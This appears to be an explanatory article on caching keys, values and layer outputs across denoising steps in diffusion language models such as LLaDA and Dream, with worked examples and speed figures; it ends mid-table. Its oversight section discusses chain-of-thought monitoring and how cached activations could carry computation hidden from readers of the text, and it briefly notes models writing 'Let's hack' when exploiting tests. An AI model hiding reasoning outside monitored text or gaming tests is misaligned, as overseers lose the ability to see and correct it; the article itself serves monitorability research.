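# Reusing stored activations across denoising steps in diffusion language models

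## What passes from one denoising step to the next

A masked diffusion language model generates text from a row of mask symbols, replacing them with words, or pieces of words, over a series of steps. It can fill the gaps in any order, and several at once, whereas most language models in use today write from left to right, one piece at a time. Two such diffusion models recur throughout the research. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, whose larger version has 8 billion parameters. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) followed with a model of 7 billion parameters that started from the weights of a left-to-right model. By the end of that year, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled the LLaDA line up to 100 billion parameters.

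In each denoising step, the network processes the partly masked text once, and the program then commits some tokens. In the original design, the network computes everything afresh from the text at every step, so only the text carries over from one step to the next. Since 2025, several methods, including dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM, have saved time by storing some of the network's activations and reusing them in later steps, although recomputing them would give slightly different values. With these methods, results of earlier computation may also carry over without being recorded in the text.

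### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. LLaDA's vocabulary has 126,464 tokens. The mask symbol marks each position whose token has not been chosen yet.

LLaDA and Dream are both Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They turn the symbol at each position into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a series of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. LLaDA 8B has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers each.

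Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of position $i$ with the keys of all the positions that $i$ may attend to, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

$$z_i = \sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j$$

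Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the division keeps the match scores from growing with that length. Each layer of LLaDA 8B runs 32 such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, so the content of one position can reach another only through keys and values. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors computed along the way, as opposed to the tokens written, are called activations.

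LLaDA's developers trained it by taking ordinary text, drawing a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, masking each token with probability $t$, and adjusting the network to predict the masked tokens from the remaining ones. At a rate of 0.3, the network receives about 70% of a passage and predicts the rest. Only the masked positions count towards the training error. Because the masked tokens may lie anywhere, LLaDA uses bidirectional attention, which lets every position attend to those before and after it.

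### One answer, step by step

Nie and colleagues demonstrate LLaDA on a word problem about how far Lily runs in 8 hours if she runs 12 kilometres per hour for 4 hours and 6 kilometres per hour after that. The user sets the length of the answer and the number of steps. The program places the question in front of a row of mask symbols and runs the network once to get probabilities for every masked position. At each of these positions, the program picks the most likely token and treats its probability as the network's confidence. It commits the most confident tokens, leaves the other positions masked, and runs the network again on the result. The answer is complete when no masks remain. LLaDA's answer is 72 kilometres, from 12 × 4 = 48 and 6 × 4 = 24.

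LLaDA uses a schedule to set how many tokens it commits at each step. Time runs from 1, when the whole answer is masked, down to 0. In a step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, a fraction $s/t$ of the masked positions stays masked on average. With 512 positions and 256 steps, this works out to two tokens per step. *Saber* (2025) describes a slower method as mainstream, in which each step commits only the most confident token, so generation takes as many steps as there are tokens. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes another common rule alongside the fixed schedule. This rule commits every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so generation is faster where the text is easy than where it is hard.

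In theory the positions should be chosen at random. Choosing them by confidence is a heuristic, but it makes a large difference to accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of LLaDA 8B scored 52.3% with random choice and 64.7% with choice by confidence. The instruction-tuned version fell from 72.0% to 12.9%, because its training answers had ended in long runs of end-of-text markers and choosing by confidence filled its answers with them. Nie and colleagues raised the score to 73.8% by dividing the answer into blocks of 32 positions, finishing the blocks from left to right, and choosing by confidence only within the current block. In practice, people therefore run the instruction-tuned model in blocks, which gives the text a partial left-to-right order that the basic scheme lacks.

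Dream follows the same general loop, but it uses the vector at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$. Left-to-right models do the same, and Ye and colleagues kept this shift so that the weights taken from such a model would remain useful.

In the standard scheme, a committed token is final. In an example from *MDPO* (2025), a model asked "What is 1+1?" commits the wrong token "problem" at the first step, keeps it to the end, and gets the answer wrong. Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean putting the mask back on a position whose prediction was not kept in the current pass. *MDPO* and other later methods add a separate technique, also called remasking, that puts the mask back on tokens already committed.

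### What the next step receives

Without a cache, the next step receives only the partly masked text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of LLaDA and Dream as taking in and outputting tokens and masks "and nothing else". The program discards the activations of every layer and the predictions it did not commit.

Suppose that, early in the problem about Lily, the network gives the token "72" a probability of 60% at the last position, while a dozen easier words elsewhere score above 90%. The program commits some of the easier words and masks the last position again. None of the prediction for that position carries over to the next step, so the network has to compute the total again from the question and the few words now in place. It may well predict 72 again, with a higher or lower probability.

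Nie and colleagues give the network no information about time, not even the step number, relying on a proof that the correct prediction for a masked position depends only on the visible tokens. Two runs that reach the same partly masked text by different routes will therefore get the same predictions from there on. This is convenient for an overseer, who can keep a copy of everything that passed between steps by saving the trajectory, the full record of the partly masked texts from the first step to the current one.

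Very little passes from one denoising step to the next compared with what the network computes. In LLaDA 8B, the keys and values at a single position come to 8,192 numbers per layer, or 262,144 over the 32 layers. A committed token is one choice out of 126,464, or about 17 bits. These figures compare only capacity, not how much of the information is useful, since the network can recompute much of what the keys and values hold from the text.

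### Why left-to-right models can keep their keys and values

A left-to-right model does not start afresh for each token. It has a causal mask, which despite the name has nothing to do with mask symbols: it is a rule that each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The effect on stored keys and values follows layer by layer. In the first layer, the key at position 5 depends on token 5 alone. Attention then mixes in content from positions 1 to 4, and the feed-forward part adds nothing from elsewhere, so the key at position 5 in the second layer depends on tokens 1 to 5. The same holds at every layer above. When the model writes token 6, no key or value at the first five positions can change. The model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, and appends the key and value to its store:

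$$K^{[1:t]} = \operatorname{concat}\left(K^{[1:t-1]},\, K^{[t]}\right)$$

The formula comes from *dKV-Cache* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and the values follow the same pattern. Such a store is an exact cache. Deleting it halfway through an answer would cause only a delay and possible rounding errors, because the model could rebuild it from the text.

Bidirectional attention removes the guarantee that stored keys and values stay exact. When LLaDA commits the token "48" at position 20, for example, the first-layer keys and values at all other positions stay the same, because each depends only on the token at its own position. But the first layer's attention mixes the new content of position 20 into the vectors at every other position, so from the second layer up, keys and values change across the whole text. This includes the positions of the question and of tokens committed long before,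 even though those tokens have not changed. A cache kept from the previous step is therefore approximate, because recomputing it would give different values.

Ma and colleagues point to a second obstacle. A diffusion model that chooses positions by confidence must compute predictions for all the candidates before it can select which ones to fill. A left-to-right model can restrict its work to the next position because the order is fixed.

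Nie and colleagues designed LLaDA on the assumption that it could not use a key-value cache. Many left-to-right models let several attention heads share one set of keys and values, mainly to keep the cache small. LLaDA has no cache to shrink, so LLaDA 8B uses 32 sets per layer, compared with 8 in the similar LLaMA3 8B.

Without stored activations, every head compares $L$ queries with $L$ keys in each pass over $L$ tokens, which makes $L^2$ comparisons. If the program commits one token per step, the answer takes $L$ passes and the total is on the order of $L^3$. With an exact cache, a left-to-right model compares one new query with at most $L$ keys for each token, so the total is on the order of $L^2$. Ma and colleagues give $L^2$ for a single step in such a model, but the figure fits the sum over all steps. For an answer of 512 tokens, not counting the question's tokens, this means about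 134 million comparisons per head and layer without the cache and about 131,000 with it. Committing two tokens per step halves the larger number, but it is still about 500 times the smaller one.

These counts overstate the difference in waiting time, since attention is only part of the work and a graphics chip performs many comparisons at once. Still, Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that diffusion language models remained substantially slower in practice than left-to-right models, even though they can generate several tokens in parallel. Caching methods aim to close that gap by reusing stored values that contain some error.

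### Why overseers care about what the text leaves out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, makes the case for overseeing models by reading their chain of thought. Many current models write out this reasoning at length before they act, and a second system can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in a test, or obey instructions planted by an attacker, have often written this explicitly, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

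Part of the case rests on the network's design. Within one pass of a left-to-right Transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. The model has to write a token to return a result from a late layer to an early one for further processing. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text at some point. Models also learn to write from human text, so the words tend to keep their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues caution that the text is an incomplete record, and that shorter stretches of reasoning can take place entirely in the activations, behind text that looks harmless. An exact cache doesn't change the argument, because everything in the cache follows from the text.

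A similar argument applies at the boundary between steps in masked diffusion models without a cache. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation that avoids anything a human can read, and suggests that the intermediate tokens of a text diffusion model could count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues classify LLaDA and Dream the same way, but suspect that half-filled texts, changing in many places at once, will be harder to follow than a chain of thought that runs from beginning to end. Their doubt seems justified, because a person can read a few words scattered among masks and may still learn very little about why the next word appeared.

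With an approximate cache, the next denoising step receives not only the current text but also vectors that the network computed from an earlier version of it. Sheffield and colleagues call it "wholly unreasonable" to treat a model as opaque only because it uses caching. This is plainly right for an exact cache, but it needs an argument for an approximate one, because the stored vectors no longer depend only on the current text, and people who rely on reading the text want to know what computation can persist outside it.

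A vector is stored if a later step uses it without computing it again. A stored vector is also hidden from the reader if it carries information that affects the answer and that a person could not get from the text.

Google's DiffusionGemma is designed to pass a vector for each position from one denoising step to the next, alongside the tokens. It builds these vectors as weighted averages of the vectors that stand for tokens, which makes them easy to translate back into words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cut the information in each vector down to the eight most likely tokens and found no loss of performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. LLaDA's keys and values, by contrast, are not constructed in a way that ties them to words.

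## Storing keys and values: dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM

Both dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM work on LLaDA and Dream without further training and change only the inference code. In most denoising steps, they run only some positions through the network and reuse stored keys and values for the others. The two methods differ in which positions' keys and values they store, and for how long.

In such a partial pass, the network runs the current token or mask at each recomputed position through all the layers. In every layer, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions, some freshly computed and some stored. It saves time by not computing queries, feed-forward outputs or predictions for the stored positions. Both methods rely on the finding that keys and values usually change little from one step to the next.

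### dKV-Cache: storing a token one step late

Ma and colleagues presented dKV-Cache at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. When applied to LLaDA, the method's main version, dKV-Cache-Decode, stores a position's keys and values only after the position has received its token. It recomputes the keys and values of masked positions at every step because they change much more.

Let $I$ be the set of all positions, including those of the question, and let $M_t$ be the set of positions that still hold a mask when step $t$ begins. The program then works as follows:

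1. In the first step, it runs the network on every position, commits a token, and stores the keys and values of the question.
2. In each later step $t$, it runs the network on the positions in $M_{t-1}$. These are the positions that are still masked and the one that received its token in the previous step.
3. It takes the keys and values of all other positions from the store.
4. It commits the next token, and adds to the store the fresh keys and values of the token from the previous step.
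5. Every $N$ steps, it discards the whole store and runs the network on every position again.

In a partial pass, the attention formula becomes

$$z_t = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_t^{M_{t-1}} \left(K_t^{I}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_t^{I}, \qquad K_t^{I} = \operatorname{concat}\left(K_{t-1}^{I \setminus M_{t-1}},\; K_t^{M_{t-1}}\right)$$

and the program assembles the values $V_t^I$ in the same way. The expression $I \setminus M_{t-1}$ stands for all positions outside $M_{t-1}$, whose keys come from the store.

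The program uses $M_{t-1}$ instead of $M_t$ to delay storage by one step. Suppose it commits a plus sign at position 2 at the end of step 1. Position 2 held a mask during that step, so the keys and values computed there are for a mask. Without the delay, the program would store these and keep using them after the plus sign replaced the mask. Instead, it recomputes position 2 in step 2, when the network first receives the plus sign as input, and stores the result. Ma and colleagues found the delay critical for accuracy. The delay also saves memory, because the keys and values to keep are determined before each pass.

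A stored key or value reflects the text as it stood one step after the program committed its token. Tokens committed later don't affect it until the next refresh. Between refreshes, the network uses older stored entries to compute new ones, so an entry can also depend on still earlier versions of the text.

The refresh ends this dependence by computing everything from the current tokens. Ma and colleagues set $N$ to 8 for LLaDA and 4 for Dream in their main tests. They write that a refresh step replaces $M_{t-1}$ with an empty set. Taken literally, this would mean the network recomputes nothing, so they presumably mean that the set of stored positions becomes empty.

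Because the program can fill positions in any order, the stored positions are scattered across the text, and collecting them from memory takes time. Ma and colleagues reduce this time by reordering the text before each pass. If positions 2, 4 and 5 of an eight-position text (numbered from 0) have tokens, the program arranges the text as 2, 4, 5, 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, with the stored positions together on the left. Once position 7 is also stored, the order becomes 2, 4, 5, 7, 0, 1, 3, 6. The program reorders the position information to match, so the network still treats each token as being in its original place.

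Dream needs a different rule because it predicts each token from the position to its left. In their main tests, Ma and colleagues store the keys and values of the position that made the prediction. Answers were much less accurate when they stored those of the position that holds the token. The position that made the prediction may still hold a mask, so the store can also contain vectors from masked positions. Ma and colleagues also tried waiting until a position both holds a fixed token and has made its own prediction, but this stricter rule is not compatible with their reordering scheme.

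### Variants for long questions and for long answers

Many tests put several worked examples before the question, so the prompt can be much longer than the answer. dKV-Cache-Prefill stores the prompt's keys and values once and never refreshes them. dKV-Cache-PD also stores the keys and values of committed answer tokens, and refreshes only those. Ma and colleagues justify not refreshing the prompt's keys and values by observing that its tokens attend mainly to one another.

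The model computes the prompt's stored vectors in the first pass, when the answer is all masks, so they contain no information about any token or prediction from later steps. Anyone with the prompt and the answer's length can recompute them.

dKV-Cache-Decode leaves the total cost on the order of $L^3$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The network has to recompute nearly all answer positions at the beginning and only a few at the end, which averages out at about half of them per step. dKV-Cache-Greedy instead recomputes a fixed number of positions in each step:

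- the position that the program is about to fill;
- the position that it filled in the previous step;
- a small window of neighbouring positions, at most 6 in the experiments.

The window can be centred on either of the two positions, and Ma and colleagues got better results centring it on the one filled in the previous step. All other positions, including those still masked, take their keys and values from the store. Each step compares a fixed number of queries with about $L$ keys, so the total over $L$ steps is on the order of $L^2$.

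dKV-Cache-Greedy requires the next position to be chosen before the network runs, so the choice cannot be based on confidence. Ma and colleagues fix a random order in advance, which considerably reduces accuracy.

The $L^2$ figure also does not include the refreshes. In the main tests, dKV-Cache-Greedy refreshes every second step, and each refresh needs a full pass. For an answer of 512 tokens, again not counting the question, the 256 full passes require about 67 million comparisons per head and layer. The 256 partial passes add only about 1 million, even if each covers eight positions. The total is about half of the 134 million needed without a cache, and it still grows with $L^3$. The cost would grow with $L^2$ only if the program never refreshed the cache, or refreshed it at intervals that grew with the length of the answer.

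### Fast-dLLM: storing everything outside the current block

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM*, use a simpler rule based on blocks. The program divides the answer into blocks of 32 positions by default and fills them from left to right, as people already do with the instruction-tuned LLaDA. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of a block, it runs the network on the whole text, including the masks to the right of the block.
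2. It stores the resulting keys and values, and uses the predictions from the same pass to commit the first token or tokens of the block.
3. In the remaining steps of the block, it runs the network only on some of the positions and takes the rest from the store.
4. When the block is full, it discards the store and starts the next block with another full pass.

Fast-dLLM has two versions, which differ in the third step. PrefixCache reuses the keys and values of the prompt and the finished blocks, which are everything to the left of the current block. The network recomputes the current block and all the masks to its right. DualCache also reuses the keys and values of the masks to the right, so the network recomputes only the current block. In both versions, the full pass at the start of a block also serves as an ordinary denoising step, so it takes no more computation than a step without a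 cache.

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), which tested Fast-dLLM on LLaDA and Dream, describes the same schedule, with refreshes only at block boundaries. MacPaw's *fast dllm mlx*, a separate implementation of the method, can also overwrite the stored keys and values of a stretch of text in place while it refines the masked positions.

Fast-dLLM needs no one-step delay because all of a finished block's tokens are already part of the input when the program stores the block's keys and values. Each full pass also computes the whole store from a single version of the text, without reading older entries, so someone who has kept the trajectory can rebuild the store from the text at the start of the current block.

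The stored vectors contain no information about tokens committed in the current block. In the first block, the prompt's keys and values come from a pass in which the whole answer was masked, and they stay the same until the block is full. If a block has 32 positions and the model commits one token per step, the last step uses vectors computed 31 steps earlier.

DualCache also stores keys and values from positions that are still masked. The network forms its prediction for a masked position layer by layer, so the keys and values in later layers may contain part of a prediction for a position that has not been filled in. Later steps in the same block can attend to this prediction as it stood at the start of the block. Neither PrefixCache nor dKV-Cache-Decode on LLaDA stores such keys and values, because both recompute every masked position at each step.

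LLaDA-V, a version of LLaDA that also takes images as input, lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues divided its answers into short blocks. They therefore treated 96 positions as one block and refreshed the store at a fixed interval rather than at block boundaries, testing intervals from 2 to 32 steps. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, speed rose from 15.9 tokens per second with the shortest interval to 28.2 with the longest.

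### One answer traced through the stores

As an example, suppose that LLaDA's answer has six positions and reads "48 + 24 = 72 km", the sum at the end of the problem about Lily. The program commits one token per step, in the order "+", "48", "24", "=", "km", "72". Fast-dLLM uses two blocks of three positions, and dKV-Cache-Decode refreshes its store every four steps. In practice, the methods might choose different tokens or a different order.

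The table lists the entries each method takes from its store. The number in brackets is the step in which the network computed them, and □ stands for a mask.

| Step | Text at the start of the step | dKV-Cache-Decode | PrefixCache | DualCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | none (full pass) | none (full pass) | none (full pass) |
| 2 | □ + □ □ □ □ | question (1) | question (1) | question (1), masks at positions 4–6 (1) |
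| 3 | 48 + □ □ □ □ | question (1), "+" (2) | question (1) | question (1), masks at positions 4–6 (1) |
| 4 | 48 + 24 □ □ □ | question (1), "+" (2), "48" (3) | none (full pass) | none (full pass) |
| 5 | 48 + 24 = □ □ | none (full pass) | question, "48 + 24" (4) | question, "48 + 24" (4) |
| 6 | 48 + 24 = □ km | question, "48 + 24 =" (5) | question, "48 + 24" (4) | question, "48 + 24" (4) |

The plus sign shows how the delay works in dKV-Cache-Decode. The program commits the plus sign at the end of step 1, recomputes its keys and values in step 2, and reuses them from step 3. In step 4, they still come from a text that contained neither "48" nor "24". The entry for "48" was computed in step 3, using the question's vectors stored in step 1 and the plus sign's vectors stored in step 2. By step 4, the store therefore combines results from three versions of the text. The full pass in step 5 replaces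 all of them.

The two versions of Fast-dLLM differ only in steps 2 and 3, because no masks remain to the right of the second block. In those steps, DualCache reuses the vectors that the network computed at position 5 when the whole answer was masked. If the network had already computed a tentative total for that position, the stored vectors may contain part of it while the program fills in "48" and "24". The full pass in step 4 recomputes these vectors with "48 + 24" in the input.

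Without a cache, the network would process the question six times and the six answer positions 36 times in total. All three methods process the question only twice. dKV-Cache-Decode reduces the total for the answer positions to 29, PrefixCache to 30 and DualCache to 24. With such a short answer, most of the saving comes from processing the question fewer times.

Ma and colleagues ran LLaDA on this problem with and without their cache. All the runs they print give the answer 72 kilometres, but the wording differs. Without a cache, the model lists speed, time and distance on separate lines. With dKV-Cache-Decode and a refresh every 4 steps, it writes the formula "Distance = Speed × Time" and fills in the numbers.

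### FlashDLM: keeping finished blocks for good

*Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Inference via Efficient KV Caching and Guided Diffusion* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes FreeCache, a caching rule that is part of the system now known as FlashDLM. FreeCache stores the prompt's keys and values at the start. It then fully unmasks one block, stores that block's keys and values, and moves on to the next.

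Hu and colleagues describe no later refresh of FreeCache's stored entries, whereas Fast-dLLM recomputes the prompt and all finished blocks at every block boundary. In FreeCache, an early block's entries therefore stay in use until the end of the answer and are never updated to reflect later text. Because the network reads these entries while it computes the next block, a late block's entries can depend on a chain of stored vectors that goes back to the first pass. Of the rules described so far, FreeCache's keeps stored results from the answer the longest.

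On GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, FreeCache alone cut Dream's time per problem from 48.05 to 10.87 seconds, and LLaDA's, with blocks of 32 positions, from 57.02 to 9.20 seconds. It is unclear how much of the savings came from storing finished blocks. The settings listed for FreeCache give a cache block of 256 tokens and an answer of at most 256 tokens, so the whole answer is a single block and only storing the prompt can save time. However, the main text gives a maximum of 1,024 tokens for the tests, which would allow four such blocks.

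The larger speed-ups for *FlashDLM* (Hu et al., 2026) also depend on a second technique, in which a small left-to-right model helps decide how many tokens to commit at once. With both techniques, the average speed-up is 12.14 times.

### How much of the speed comes from the cache

The table below shows results on GSM8K with answers of 256 positions, where the cache is the only change from each baseline. The baselines differ because the two groups used different GPUs and prompts. Ma and colleagues gave LLaDA no worked examples and gave Dream eight, while Wu and colleagues gave both models five.

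| Method | Model | Tokens per second without cache | Tokens per second with cache | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | 14.3 | 27.5 | 1.9× |
| dKV-Cache-Greedy with window (random order) | LLaDA | 15.2 | 24.8 | 1.6× |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | Dream | 15.1 | 31.6 | 2.1× |
| dKV-Cache-Prefill | Dream | 15.1 | 53.6 | 3.6× |
| dKV-Cache-PD | Dream | 15.1 | 50.2 | 3.3× |
| PrefixCache | LLaDA | 6.7 | 21.2 | 3.2× |
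| PrefixCache | Dream | 9.1 | 32.5 | 3.6× |

The refresh interval largely explains the results for LLaDA with dKV-Cache. If every second step is a full pass, the cache can at most double the speed, and dKV-Cache-Greedy achieved speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.7 times across the six tests. dKV-Cache-Decode runs a full pass every eighth step and processes half of the answer positions in the average partial pass, so it recomputes about 56% of the answer positions overall. The speed-up would be about 1.8 times if time depended only on the number of positions. The measured speed-ups were 1.83 on HumanEval and 1.86 on MBPP, two programming tests with answers of 512 positions. Storing the question may explain the small difference.

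Ma and colleagues report overall speedups of 2 to 10 times for dKV-Cache. The tenfold speedup came from running Dream on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with five worked examples in the prompt and only 128 positions in the answer. dKV-Cache-Prefill raised the speed from 7.4 to 75.4 tokens per second. On HumanEval, where the prompt had no worked examples, the same variant was only 1.4 times as fast as the baseline. The largest gain therefore comes from storing the prompt, whose vectors contain nothing from the later steps of the answer. This is good news for anyone concerned about hidden computation, because a program can save much of the time without storing any results from the answer.

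Some of the higher figures for Dream also include a reduction in the number of steps. On the same GPQA questions, Ma and colleagues report an 18.9-fold speed-up for dKV-Cache-Prefill with 64 steps over a baseline with 128. Halving the steps doubles the speed even without a cache. The cache can also slow the program down when it processes only one text at a time, because moving scattered entries in and out of memory can take more time than the cache saves.

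Wu and colleagues report a speedup of 2 to 3.6 times from their cache alone, though some of their results are lower, such as 1.3 times for LLaDA on HumanEval with answers of 256 positions. The cache uses little extra memory. For a prompt and an answer of 256 tokens each, peak memory rose from 15.07 gigabytes to 15.63 with PrefixCache and to 15.36 with DualCache.

For the same lengths, the reported counts are 7.68 trillion arithmetic operations without a cache, 3.84 trillion with PrefixCache and 0.48 trillion with DualCache. These counts are in the same proportion as 512, 256 and 32 positions, so they appear to describe one partial pass in the first block. They leave out the full pass at the start of each block. If the program commits one token per step, DualCache processes an average of 47 positions per step, which reduces the operations about 11-fold instead of 16-fold.

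Fast-dLLM's headline speed-ups also depend on committing several tokens at once. The program applies the threshold rule within the current block, usually at a confidence of 0.9, and always commits at least one token. With LLaDA on GSM8K at 256 positions, the rule raised the speed from 6.7 to 16.5 tokens per second without a cache. The cache alone raised it to 21.2, and the two together raised it to 54.4, or 8.1 times the baseline.

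In most of the tests on LLaDA, the cache sped up generation less with threshold decoding than without it. At 512 positions on GSM8K, the cache made generation 3.3 times as fast without the threshold but only 1.9 times as fast with it. One likely reason is that threshold decoding takes fewer steps per block, so the full pass at the start of each block makes up a larger share of the work.

The highest speedup, 27.6 times, comes from LLaDA on GSM8K with eight worked examples and 1,024 answer positions. Without either technique, the program took 1,024 steps of 0.26 seconds each, or 266 seconds per answer. The threshold reduced this to about 100 steps and 26 seconds. Adding DualCache shortened each step to 0.09 seconds and the total to 12 seconds. Threshold decoding accounts for a factor of 13.3, and the cache for the remaining factor of 2.1.

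The cache would have contributed more if the number of steps had not risen from about 100 to about 140. In the tests with 256 positions, the program also committed fewer tokens per step with the cache, averaging 3.01 compared with 3.25 without it. The most plausible explanation is that the reused keys and values lowered the network's confidence at some positions, so fewer tokens reached the threshold in each step.

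## Storing layer outputs and choosing what to recompute: dLLM-Cache and its successors

dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM store only keys and values, and both recompute them by a rule fixed in advance. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dLLM-Cache*, also store the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and they use changes in the activations to choose part of what the network recomputes. They presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It too works on LLaDA and Dream without further training. Several later methods also let the running model influence what to refresh, but they use different signals.

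### What dLLM-Cache stores

In each layer of LLaDA and Dream, the attention part and the feed-forward part add their outputs to the vector at a position. If $x^{(l)}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, then

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the attention output and $f^{(l)}$ the feed-forward output. A program that has stored both outputs can take a position through the layer with two additions.

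Unlike in dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM, every answer position therefore passes through all the layers and gets a prediction in each step, even if most of the computation for that prediction was done in an earlier step.

The cache holds four vectors per position and layer: the key, the value, the attention output and the feed-forward output. For LLaDA 8B, that makes 524,288 numbers per token, twice as many as the keys and values alone. At two bytes per number, this takes about one megabyte per token. On GSM8K, peak memory rose from 16.94 to 17.93 gigabytes, which is consistent with caching a text of roughly a thousand tokens.

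### The refresh schedule

dLLM-Cache treats the prompt and the answer separately. It has three settings: the prompt interval $K_p$, the answer interval $K_r$ and the update share $\rho$. Liu and colleagues number the steps backwards, from the total number down to 1, and the program works as follows:

1. In the first step, it runs the network on the whole text and stores all four vectors for every position and layer.
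2. When the step number is a multiple of $K_p$, it recomputes the prompt's entries.
3. When the step number is a multiple of $K_r$, it recomputes the answer's entries.
4. In all other steps, it makes a partial update of the answer.

In a partial update, each layer first computes the current value vector $v_j$ of every answer position $j$ from the vector that enters the layer. It then compares this with the stored value vector $\tilde v_j$ by cosine similarity:

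$$s_j = \frac{v_j^{\top}\,\tilde v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert\,\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it decreases as the angle between them grows. The layer selects the fraction $\rho$ of answer positions with the lowest similarity, rounding the number of positions down. It recomputes the keys, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs at these positions and reuses the stored ones at the others. Since it has already computed new value vectors at every answer position for the comparison, it replaces all the stored value vectors for the answer.

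Liu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.25 in their main tests, so with 256 answer positions, each layer recomputes 64. They chose value vectors as the signal because these take little compute to produce and changes in them correlate with changes in the layer's outputs.

The comparison still takes some work. For an answer of $r$ positions in a text of $n$, they put the cost of a partial update at

$$2rd^2 + 8\hat r d^2 + 4\hat r n d + 6\hat r d m$$

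operations per layer, where $\hat r = \rho r$ is the number of selected positions, $d$ the length of a vector and $m$ the width of the feed-forward part. The first term is the cost of the value vectors for the whole answer. In LLaDA 8B, $m$ is three times $d$, so a partial update costs about a third as much as recomputing the whole answer, although it covers only a quarter of the positions.

### One partial update by hand

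Suppose LLaDA's answer to the problem about Lily has eight positions and will eventually read "48 + 24 = 72 km in total". In one step, the program runs a full pass over the text "48 + □ □ □ □ □ □" and then commits "24" at position 3. The next step is a partial update with $\rho = 0.25$, so each layer recomputes two of the eight positions.

In the first layer, seven positions hold the same symbol as before, so their value vectors are unchanged and their similarity is exactly 1. Position 3 now holds "24" instead of a mask, so its value vector has changed, and the similarity might be 0.2. Position 3 takes the first of the two places. The other seven are tied for the second, so the choice among them depends on rounding errors or the positions' order in memory. Suppose position 5, where the total belongs, is chosen.

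The first layer now computes new keys and outputs for positions 3 and 5. Position 5 can attend to "24" for the first time, and its attention output changes. The other six positions reuse outputs from the step in which position 3 was still a mask. These old outputs are added to unchanged inputs, so the second layer receives the same vectors as before at those positions.

At the second layer, the similarity is therefore 1 at these six positions and lower at positions 3 and 5. The method picks positions 3 and 5 again at this layer and every layer above. The table shows which vectors are new from the second layer upward.

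| Positions | Value | Key | Attention output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ("24") | new | new | new | new |
| 5 (mask) | new | new | new | new |
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 | computed again, same result | old | old | old |
| Question | old | old | old | old |

After the pass, the prediction for position 5 takes "24" into account, but the predictions for positions 4, 6, 7 and 8 are unchanged from the previous step. If the program now commits "=" at position 4, it relies on a confidence computed before "24" was in the text.

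The same reasoning applies to longer answers. Apart from rounding, a layer can detect a change only at positions whose token is new or which a lower layer has recomputed. When the program commits one token in an answer of 256 positions, the first layer selects that position and 63 unchanged ones, and the layers above are confined to the same 64. Liu and colleagues expect the selection to stay largely the same from one layer to the next because each layer transforms vectors smoothly, but this limit on where layers can detect changes is a simpler reason. The limit may also help explain why choosing positions at random worked less well in their tests, since a random choice often misses the new token.

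In dLLM-Cache, a tentative prediction of "72" at a masked position can stay unchanged until the next refresh of the answer, as long as no layer selects that position for recomputation.

### Refreshing the prompt and the answer at different times

When the program refreshes only the answer, it uses the prompt's stored keys and values, which may be much older. When it refreshes only the prompt, the prompt's positions attend to the answer's keys and values, some of which may also be old. Only a step that refreshes both computes everything from the current text.

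The refresh intervals determine whether any step after the first recomputes the whole text. For the base version of LLaDA on GSM8K, $K_p$ is 25 and $K_r$ is 5, so every prompt refresh coincides with an answer refresh. For the instruction-tuned version on the same problems, the intervals are 50 and 7. The smallest number divisible by both is 350, but the answer takes only 256 steps. If the program follows the algorithm as published, it therefore never recomputes the whole text after the first step, and later entries can depend on a chain of stored vectors going back to that step.

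Liu and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error from reuse assumes that each answer refresh brings the error to about zero, which holds only when the prompt's cached entries are also fresh. Their estimate of the computation required counts every prompt refresh as a pass over the whole text.

### How much faster dLLM-Cache is

$K_p$ ranges from 5 to 100 and $K_r$ from 1 to 8, depending on the model and task. The table shows some of the results, measured on one graphics card processing eight texts at a time.

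| Model | Task | $K_p$ / $K_r$ | Tokens per second without cache | Tokens per second with cache | Speed-up | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | GSM8K | 50 / 7 | 6.95 | 29.75 | 4.3× | 5.8× |
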